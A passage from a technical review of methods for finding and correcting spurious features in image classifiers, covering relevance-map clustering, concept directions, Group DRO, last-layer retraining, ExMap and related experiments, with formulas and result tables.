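The researchers used 120 training images from Waterbirds and 200 from CelebA, so each answer represents about 40 images in Waterbirds and about 800 in CelebA. Most of the answers came from workers on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, but medical experts answered for the skin lesions.

The last step uses label spreading, a standard algorithm that passes labels along a graph of similar images. It repeats this update until the values stop changing:

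$$F \leftarrow \alpha S F + (1-\alpha) Y$$

$Y$ has a row for each image and a column for each answer, with a 1 where a person gave that answer and zeros elsewhere. $S$ contains the similarities between images, scaled so that images with many neighbours don't dominate. $F$ starts equal to $Y$ and holds the values as they spread between images. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight neighbours get relative to the original answers. Dividing each row of the final $F$ by its sum gives the probability that the model's attention was correct for that image.

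The clustering example has four relevance maps, two of a bird and two of water, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. Suppose a person labels one bird map as correct and one water map as incorrect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the unlabelled bird map then has a 79% probability of being correct and the unlabelled water map has 21%. If the similarity across pairs rises to 0.5, the probabilities become 57% and 43%. Labels therefore spread reliably only when the attention patterns are well separated, and any labelling mistakes spread in the same way.

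On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose from 78.2% with 60 labels to 85.9% with 90 and 89.1% with 120, and further labels made almost no difference. The similarity of attention maps within clusters levels off at about the same number. Researchers can measure this similarity before anyone labels an image, so it may help them decide how many images to label. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 200 labels.

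### The crowd study

Xuan and colleagues also tested whether people find it easier to judge attention than to label spurious features. They drew 120 random images each from Waterbirds and NICO, a set of animal photographs with eight classes and eight contexts. In the labeling task, workers chose the best description of the main background from a list, and in the attention task, they chose between two descriptions of the highlighted region. A separate group of 60 workers did each task. Xuan and colleagues measured agreement as the share of workers who gave the most common answer for an image.

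| Dataset | Task | Average time per image | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4.9 seconds | 81.9% |
| Waterbirds | Attention | 4.5 seconds | 94.6% |
| NICO | Background | 7.9 seconds | 70.1% |
| NICO | Attention | 5.3 seconds | 95.1% |

On Waterbirds, judging the attention in an image took about as long as labelling its background, so most of the saving comes from labelling fewer images. At these speeds, one person could judge the attention in 120 images in 9 minutes but would need six and a half hours to label the backgrounds of all 4,795 training images.

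The difference in agreement is large, but high agreement doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Sixty people can all give the same wrong answer, for instance when a coarse map covers both a duck's feet and the water around them. Agreement also depends on the number of options, since the most common answer always gets at least half the votes when there are two options but can get as little as an eighth when there are eight. Agreement will also be high if the model attended to the animal in nearly every image, because the same answer is then obviously right each time.

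A correct answer still describes only the attention map, which can look right even when the network relied on a tint or the absence of a patch.

### Finding the remaining examples of a feature

Once a cluster has revealed a suspicious feature, the next task is to find every image that contains it. Pahde and colleagues do this with a loop:

1. Take a few images with the feature, for example from a cluster of relevance maps, and label them as positive.
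2. Fit a concept direction, which separates their activations from those of the other images.
3. Score all images currently labelled as lacking the feature, and sort them from highest to lowest.
4. Have a person inspect the top of the list and correct the labels.
5. Refit the direction with the corrected labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

The loop rechecks only images labelled as negative, so it doesn't correct wrong labels among the starting examples. It can also miss other versions of a feature. If all the starting images show white rulers, photographs with transparent rulers may never score high enough for anyone to inspect. Checking some of the lowest-scoring positives and a random sample of negatives would help with both problems.

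Pahde and colleagues tested the approach on four medical datasets. They added an artificial feature to some examples in one class of each dataset, and in three of the datasets they also studied features that were already there.

| Dataset | Examples | Existing features | Added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 skin-lesion photographs | Rulers, plasters, skin markings, reflections | Black microscope-like circle in 20% of melanomas |
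| HyperKvasir | 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert (subset) | 28,878 chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL | 21,837 electrical recordings of the heart | None studied | Static noise in 50% of recordings with one condition |

They used average precision to measure how well the concept directions ranked unseen images. For each image with the feature, they calculated what share of the images ranked at or above it have the feature, then averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

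| Feature | ResNet-50, first block | ResNet-50, third block | Vision transformer, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ruler | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Microscope circle | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Timestamp | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Pacemaker | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for brightness show that the loop can handle features with no location. The pacemaker scores depend most on the layer.

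The area under the ROC curve, another common measure, can make a ranking look better than it is. It is the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image without it. For timestamps in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, it was 0.98, but average precision was only 0.43. When a feature is rare, even if only a small share of clean images score high, they can outnumber the images that have the feature, and the person inspecting the images has to look through them all.

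These experiments fitted the directions with existing labels, so they measure how well the ranking works with many labelled examples, not how quickly the loop improves from a few. For rulers, plasters and pacemakers, the true precision may be higher than reported, because an example that contains the object but lacks the label counts as an error when the direction finds it.

### A shortcut created by preprocessing

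Researchers can introduce a spurious feature when they prepare the data. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes the skull and other tissue around the brain. They used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people, matched by age and sex.

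They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans: the originals and three black-and-white versions, each with and without skull-stripping. The black-and-white versions, made at three different thresholds, keep shapes but remove the texture of the grey and white matter. Skull-stripping raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Removing the texture from the stripped scans had little effect on accuracy, which was 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6% at the three thresholds. The average relevance maps were concentrated along the edge of the brain, where the software had cut.

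Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the relevance maps, but their main evidence comes from these comparisons and the average maps. They trained a separate network on each version of the scans, so the accuracies show that shape is enough to classify the scans, but not that the network trained on ordinary stripped scans ignored texture. The relevance maps only partly support that second conclusion, because the correlations between maps with and without texture were 0.51 to 0.58.

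It is also debatable whether the brain's outline is spurious. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. But the outline in a skull-stripped scan also depends on the software that drew it, so it can be unreliable despite its medical basis. On scans from the researchers' own hospital, accuracy with skull-stripping fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, which eliminated its advantage. Accuracy without skull-stripping was 72.3%, about the same as before. The researchers found that skull-stripping had shifted brain volumes differently in the two datasets, which may explain the drop.

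### Can explanations reveal an unknown feature?

In most of these examples, the researchers knew or suspected what the spurious feature was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations can confirm a suspected spurious feature when it is visible, but often fail to reveal one that nobody suspects.

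In one study, researchers added one of three features to all the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The researchers then used four methods that map important pixels to compare networks that had learned to rely on the added feature with normal networks.

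Maps from networks that relied on the tag usually highlighted it when it was in the image, but maps from normal networks often did too. The table shows how closely each map matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, normal | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
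| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the maps hardly distinguished the two kinds of network. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

To simulate someone who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the maps for bone age did differ. Three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. But someone with only one network couldn't make this comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a hospital tag caused it.

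The user study provides more direct evidence. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In effect, a random half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious features, which only one group of participants received. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

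| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the biased model only when they were warned and also had concept scores, which require someone to name the concept in advance. Without a warning, explanations still lowered the biased model's median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 indicates doubt and wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from using the model.

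### How far clusters answer the objection

Comparing whole clusters removes one difficulty, which is that someone who looks at individual images may never see the feature. If a tag appears in 1% of a class, ten random images have about a 10% chance of including a tagged one. If the tagged images form their own cluster, a person who inspects every cluster will see several of them together. Seeing similar images together also makes the feature easier to notice, as with the padded borders in the aeroplane photographs.

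Clustering doesn't correct errors in the maps. If the maps highlight a tag that the network ignores, the tagged images may still form a convincing cluster. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or relevance propagation, so their false-alarm figures may not apply to the maps in this procedure, but the risk of false alarms is a reason to test any suspected feature directly.

Subtle features are also difficult to find. Adebayo and colleagues note that a method that clusters pieces of images could find a tag but not a blur. Clustering hidden-layer relevance scores can do better. In the chest X-ray experiment, Pahde and colleagues found a clear cluster of brightened images, although pictures of what individual neurons responded to did not reveal the brightness. But they had added the brightness themselves and knew what to look for. The user study did not include clusters, so it did not show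 whether people without that knowledge would recognise the feature. Repeating the study with clusters in place of single maps would help test this.

### Removing or inserting the feature

The most direct test of reliance is the kind that Nauta and colleagues ran on the skin patches, which changes the feature and compares the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues used an insertion test to decide which of their networks counted as biased. They took images without the feature that the network did not assign to the suspected class $j$, inserted the feature, and counted how many predictions switched to $j$:

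$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for the original image and $f(x^{+})$ is the prediction after insertion. They called a network biased if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. Many real networks will fall in between, and for these the score is more useful as a measure of how strongly the network relies on the feature.

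Pahde and colleagues inserted their artificial features into all test examples. With the microscope circle, a ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 87% to 28%, and the share of other lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. With static noise in the heart recordings, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false positive rate for the affected condition rose from 0% to 43%. A feature can therefore have a strong effect even when overall accuracy barely changes, so it's important to count how many predictions move to the suspected class.

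Inserting a ruler into pictures of harmless moles shows whether it can push the network towards "melanoma", while removing a ruler from a picture of a melanoma shows whether the prediction for that picture depended on it. If the picture also has skin markings that the network associates with melanoma, removing the ruler may not change the prediction, even if the network uses rulers in other pictures.

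The edit itself can also affect the prediction, so the test needs a control. Suppose pasting a hospital tag into 50 X-rays changes the network's prediction to the suspected class for 45 of them, while pasting in a blank rectangle of the same size does so for 3. The scores are 0.90 and 0.06, which is good evidence that the content of the tag matters. If the blank rectangle changed 40 predictions, most of the effect would come from pasting in a rectangle, whatever it contained.

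Concept directions can help with the editing. Pahde and colleagues propagate an image's concept score back to its pixels to map where the feature is. Thresholding the map gives a mask for cutting the feature out and pasting it into other images. The masks need checking, because the maps for the microscope circle marked only its border and missed most of its area.

These tests need no retraining, and a few dozen images per suspected feature may be enough to detect a strong effect. They work best for objects such as tags and rulers and for simple changes such as brightness. Gender in a portrait is much harder to edit, because a realistic change also alters the face, hair and often clothes, any of which could have changed the prediction.

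## Relabelling examples and retraining the model

Training with clusters requires a group label for each example, which usually combines its class with its cluster. For example, if clustering all Waterbirds images separates water scenes from land scenes, combining the two clusters with the two classes gives four pseudo-groups, which ideally match the true groups. Clusters found within a single class are already pseudo-groups.

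Pseudo-group labels can replace true labels in any method that needs them. Two common choices are Group DRO and last-layer retraining.

### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step and was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight $q_g$ and adjust these weights gradually:

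$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the group weights change. The network then takes an ordinary training step, with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. For example, suppose all four groups start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the losses stay fixed.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After 1 update | After 10 updates |
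|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.029 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.968 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.001 |

In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as the network concentrated on them, and weight would shift to other groups.

Group DRO can fail if the network memorises the training set. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, so no group has a high loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by penalising large weights far more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

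| Dataset | Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions make ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit every image minimises the average loss by fitting the rare groups poorly. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high on those groups.

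The model also generalises less well on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, their best setting, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

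This adjustment is riskier with inferred groups. A stray cluster of five images would have 0.89 added to its loss, and training might concentrate on those five images, so it's safer to merge very small clusters first. Mislabelled images cause a similar problem. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), if one group has far more label noise than the others, the network either overfits the noise or never reaches equal losses. A cluster of mislabelled images has a high loss, just like a neglected minority group, so someone should look at the images before training on the clusters.

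A simpler alternative to Group DRO is to sample equally from every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. Equal sampling gives every group the same weight even when some are harder to learn. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a small example in which no fixed weighting finds the solution with the lowest worst-case loss.

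### Last-layer retraining

Group DRO has to train the whole network again. Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the reference model's features and changes only how the output layer weights them. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep every image in the smallest group, and sample the same number from each of the others.
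3. Run these images through the network and save the activations that enter the output layer.
4. Discard the output layer and fit a logistic regression to the saved activations.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced sample contains only 532 images for fitting 2,048 weights. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues penalize the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.

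The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as Group DRO. Reusing training images for the balanced set worked significantly worse than using held-out ones. This is probably because the network has memorised many of its training images, so their activations make the minority examples look easier than new ones would be.

Last-layer retraining depends on the network having already learned the core features, because the last layer can only use what the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with networks trained on ImageNet, which tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. They took images whose shape and texture indicated different classes and measured how often the network chose the class that matched the shape. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this rate from 21.4%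 to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends the idea to features from all layers, in case earlier layers contain useful information that the last layer has lost. Most of the features it selects still come from the deeper layers.

### ExMap

*ExMap* combines relevance maps with last-layer retraining and needs no group labels:

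1. Compute a pixel relevance map for the predicted class of every validation image, and shrink the maps.
2. Cluster the maps of all classes together, using spectral clustering. The largest gap among the ten smallest eigenvalues gives the number of clusters.
3. Combine each image's cluster with its class to get its pseudo-group.
4. Sample equally from the pseudo-groups and refit the last layer. The penalty strength is the one that gives the highest accuracy on the worst pseudo-group.

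The paper compares the result with those from GEORGE, which clusters activations, and from true group labels. All three methods refit the last layer in the same way, so the differences should come mainly from the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the coloured digits, 99% of the images follow a correlation between colour and class. The last two columns use versions of UrbanCars with a single spurious feature.

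| Groups used for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.8% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| GEORGE clusters | 91.7% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| ExMap clusters | 92.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| True labels | 92.1% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

ExMap outperforms GEORGE on every dataset, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. How the groups are used matters much more, since switching GEORGE from Group DRO to last-layer retraining on validation images added 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.6 on CelebA.

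The Waterbirds results are weak evidence about the quality of the clusters, because the validation images are already balanced between backgrounds within each class, and refitting on them without any grouping works about as well. CelebA is a better test because only 182 of its 19,867 validation images show blond men. On CelebA, ExMap produced about 95% of the gain achieved with true labels.

The strongest evidence for relevance maps comes from the version of UrbanCars with two spurious features. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the average when one or both features were unusual.

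| Groups used for retraining | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| True labels for background only | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| True labels for object only | 16.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| True labels for both | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| GEORGE clusters | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| ExMap clusters | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

ExMap more than halved the loss when both features were unusual, while GEORGE hardly reduced it. ExMap also improved on ordinary training in every column, but using true labels for a single feature did not. Someone who labels groups by hand has to choose which features to label, while clustering can pick up several at once.

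### The foreground-only test

*ExMap* also tested its Waterbirds networks on images with the background removed. A network that relies on the bird should lose little accuracy.

| Groups used for retraining | Average accuracy, normal images | Average accuracy, bird only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.1% | 44.2% | 53.9 |
| True labels | 94.6% | 64.7% | 29.9 |
| GEORGE clusters | 96.5% | 73.2% | 23.3 |
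| ExMap clusters | 96.0% | 78.5% | 17.5 |

Surprisingly, the groups inferred by ExMap and GEORGE both did better than the true groups. The paper attributes this to relevance maps showing only what matters for the prediction, whereas activations also contain irrelevant information. That might explain why ExMap did better than GEORGE, but not why GEORGE, which clusters activations, also did better than the true labels.

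One possible explanation is that the inferred groups are finer than the true ones. True labels divide the backgrounds only into land and water, so a balanced sample may still pair waterbirds mostly with oceans and landbirds mostly with lakes. The last layer could then use the difference between oceans and lakes to classify the birds. The researchers tried between 2 and 15 k-means clusters, which would give up to 30 pseudo-groups. Balancing across that many groups could remove some of these smaller correlations.

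Finer groups also leave fewer images for refitting the last layer. If there are ten pseudo-groups and the smallest has 15 images, the balanced sample has 150 images, compared with 532 for the true groups. With so few images, the best penalty may be stronger and leave fewer features in use, possibly fewer background features too. Comparing ExMap with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of its advantage comes from the smaller sample.

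The clusters may also separate images by which features the network used to classify them. If waterbirds recognised by the bill and those recognised by the lake end up in different pseudo-groups, equal sampling ensures that the bill group is well represented. This explanation would most favour grouping by reliance, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The result may also come from how the test measures accuracy. Landbirds make up 78% of the Waterbirds test images, so a classifier that labelled every image "landbird" would score about 78% on the bird-only images, almost the same as ExMap. The ordinary network's 44.2% means it misclassified at least two in five landbirds, even if it got every waterbird wrong. The blank background evidently made it more likely to predict "waterbird". The scores may therefore partly reflect how strongly a blank area biases each network towards one class, which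 would make them a weaker measure of how well it recognises birds.

There are other reasons to treat this test, for now, as weak evidence that inferred groups are better than true ones. The ordinary network's score conflicts with the much higher one in Kirichenko and colleagues' version of the test. The *ExMap* paper also reports two different average accuracies for the network retrained with true labels, 94.6% here and 96.7% in the main comparison. On normal images, ExMap and true labels gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy. Measuring accuracy for each class on several kinds of replacement background would give a clearer answer.

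### Relabelling with finer classes

The methods described so far use groups to weight or sample the data, but the network still predicts the original classes. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) trains the network to predict the pseudo-groups instead.

They first run a captioning model on every image and extract the nouns and adjectives from the captions. Removing words that occur fewer than ten times leaves 144 words for Waterbirds, about four per image. Even incorrect captions can be useful. For example, the word "phone" picked out CelebA pictures of people holding a hand to their face, a real visual pattern that the captions mislabelled.

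They then score how strongly each word $a$ affects the network's accuracy on each class $c$:

$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh \left| \log \frac{\text{Acc}(c, \text{with } a)}{\text{Acc}(c, \text{without } a)} \right|$$

The score is 0 if the word makes no difference and approaches 1 as the difference grows. If the network is right on 95% of waterbirds whose captions mention the ocean and on 60% of the rest, the ratio is 1.58, its logarithm is 0.46, and the score is 0.43. If the network is right on 50% of landbirds with "pool" in the caption and 98% of those without it, the score is 0.59. The absolute value ensures that words linked to mistakes also score highly. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 87.3% to 79.2%.

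Each image gets a list of 144 numbers. A word in its caption contributes the word's score for the image's class, and every other entry is zero. K-means divides these lists into $K = 3$ clusters across all classes, and each image gets a new label:

$$\text{new label} = \text{cluster} + (\text{class} - 1) \times K$$

Landbirds (class 1) get labels 1 to 3, and waterbirds (class 2) get labels 4 to 6. For example, a landbird in cluster 2 gets label 2, and a waterbird in cluster 2 gets label 5. The network gets a new output layer with six outputs and trains on batches with equal numbers of examples from each cluster within a class. Classes whose clusters differ more in size get a larger share of each batch. To classify a new image, the method divides the predicted label by 3 and rounds up, so label 5 gives class 2.

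Retraining may create new spurious correlations, so Zheng and colleagues recompute the scores and clusters in every training round. They choose the final network by its average accuracy across sets of validation images that share a word, which requires no group labels. The table compares their results with those of ordinary training and the best of the other methods they tested that use no group labels. ImageNet-9 is a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. The first two rows show worst-group accuracy, and the others show average accuracy.

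| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Finer classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| CelebA | 45.7% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
| NICO | 42.6% | 52.8% | 65.3% |

The CelebA figure is below ExMap's 84.4%, and both are below the 86.1% reached by Garg and colleagues' classification tree, which also trains on finer classes. ExMap scores higher on Waterbirds partly because it refits on balanced validation images, whereas Zheng and colleagues train on the skewed training set. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with last-layer retraining is unreliable because their version, which used validation group labels, reached only 80.2% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA, far below the figures Kirichenko and colleagues report.

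Relabelling is only part of the reason the method works. When Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing equal sampling within classes lowered worst-group accuracy the most. Replacing the scores with a record of which words were present also lowered accuracy, so information about the network's behaviour helps.

However, that information describes sets of images, not individual ones. Two waterbird images with the same words in their captions get the same list of numbers, even if the network relied on the background for only one of them. On CelebA, retraining reduced the network's reliance on spurious features for the blond class but increased it for the non-blond class.

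### Removing a direction from the network

If someone has already found a concept direction for the spurious feature, they can remove it from the activations without retraining. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduces this as part of Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version adds a step after one layer of the network:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

Here $x$ contains the image's activations, $v$ is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the feature. The first term removes the part of $x$ along $v$, and the second replaces it with the part of $z$ along $v$. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

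The formula removes the spurious feature without affecting other features if the network represents them at right angles to $v$. The earlier ruler example, in which brightness affects both neurons and a ruler affects only the first, shows what happens otherwise. The covariance direction is (1, 0), the classifier direction is (1, −1) before scaling, and the average clean image is (1, 1).

| Image | Original activations | After removing covariance direction | After removing classifier direction |
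|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, dim | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| No ruler, bright | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ruler, dim | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Ruler, bright | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Removing the covariance direction makes images with and without a ruler identical, but it also erases the brightness information in the first neuron, even in clean images. If the network needs that information, it will make new mistakes on those images. Removing the classifier direction leaves clean images unchanged, but a ruler still adds 0.5 to both neurons, so it looks like a slight increase in brightness and now affects the second neuron too. In this example, measuring the ruler with the classifier direction and subtracting it along the covariance direction would avoid both problems.

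Removing the direction for a spurious feature can do more damage when the feature is correlated with the class. A "water" direction fitted to the whole Waterbirds training set also contains most of the difference between landbirds and waterbirds, so removing it would also remove much of the information about which kind of bird is shown.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that the projective version harms predictions on clean images. It proposes applying the correction only to inputs that meet a chosen condition, which harmed those predictions less. However, any affected image that the condition misses is left uncorrected.

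The augmentative version of ClArC adds the feature instead. It uses the same formula, with $z$ set to the average activation of images that have the feature. During further training, it adds the feature to random images from all classes, so the feature no longer helps predict the class. The layers before the insertion stay fixed, and the later ones learn to ignore the feature.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* first tested this approach by changing the images themselves. Some networks trained on digits with one coloured class were only about 10% accurate when every test image had that colour. After further training with the colour added to all classes, every network was nearly as accurate on coloured test images as on the normal test set. On ImageNet, the results varied. Adding a jigsaw-puzzle pattern to every validation image made the comparison network's accuracy fall sharply, while the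 corrected network was still about 50% accurate. The correction made almost no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but the watermark had little effect on either network.

When the researchers added the feature to activations instead, the best layer depended on the feature. The jigsaw pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input, and mannequin heads at a deep layer. The corrected networks were much more accurate than uncorrected ones when the feature was present, but the researchers had used the same concept direction to insert the feature in both training and testing. The result therefore shows that the networks learned to ignore that direction, which may not have matched the intended feature. Relevance maps showed that a corrected network still used part of a coloured pattern on ocarinas.

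### When core and spurious features are entangled

Last-layer retraining has a similar problem if the same activation contains both core and spurious information. Reducing its weight suppresses information about the background but also loses information about the bird.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, measured this on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and masks marking the bird in each training image. For each of the 2,048 activations, they compared how much it depended on pixels inside and outside the mask. A linear classifier using all the activations had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 activations that depended most on the bird raised the accuracy to 67.7%, so even knowing exactly where the background was helped only moderately.

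They then used group labels to learn a linear transformation that splits the activations into three parts, for the bird, the background and everything else. A classifier fitted to the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of a classifier fitted to the original activations with balanced data. The model's activations contained the information about the bird, but it was spread across activations that also described the background.

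In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) attribute much of this entanglement to average pooling, the step that turns each feature map into a single number. Suppose one channel responds to both bills and water. Its values at four positions are (4, 0, 0, 0) for a waterbird on land and (0, 2, 1, 1) for a landbird on water. These values clearly differ, but both sets average to 1, so after pooling this channel can't help the last layer tell the images apart, whatever weight it has.

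To measure the effect, Chew and Wang used Dominoes images, which pair a digit (the spurious half) with an object (the core half). They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core half's share of the total change measures how much the network relies on it.

| Method | Reliance on the core half |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
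| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| Retraining the last layer and the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% |
| Training on data with no spurious correlation | 95.6% |

In the ordinarily trained network, whole feature maps responded about equally to both halves, but single positions within them usually responded to only one. Deep Attention Reweighting uses this by replacing the plain average over positions with a weighted one. A small attention module computes each position's weight from the image's feature maps. Chew and Wang train this module and the last layer on a small balanced dataset and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The module receives no information about where a position lies in the image, so it can locate the object only by its content.

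They tested the method on six datasets with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy on the minority groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Deep Attention Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (generated photographs) | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
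| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

These figures cover all minority groups together and come from networks without pretraining, so they are not comparable with the worst-group accuracies above. In the table, Deep Attention Reweighting did better than last-layer retraining on all six datasets, but the gains of 1.2 to 4.0 points are much smaller than the rise in reliance on the core half might suggest. On Dominoes, for example, reliance rose by 13.6 points but accuracy by only 3.4. Average pooling seems to limit last-layer retraining, but feature quality probably limits accuracy more, since Chew and Wang found that training the network with a method designed to learn better features improved both approaches.

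The attention module also needs the core and spurious features to be in at least partly different parts of the image. On coloured digits, where the colour covers exactly the same pixels as the digit, it did no better than last-layer retraining. A bluish tint over a skin lesion would pose the same problem.

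## Choosing, collecting and generating data

The retraining methods above mostly reweight or resample images already in the dataset. Groups can also guide changes to the dataset by showing which images to keep, which kinds are missing and what to generate.

### How SLIM selects images

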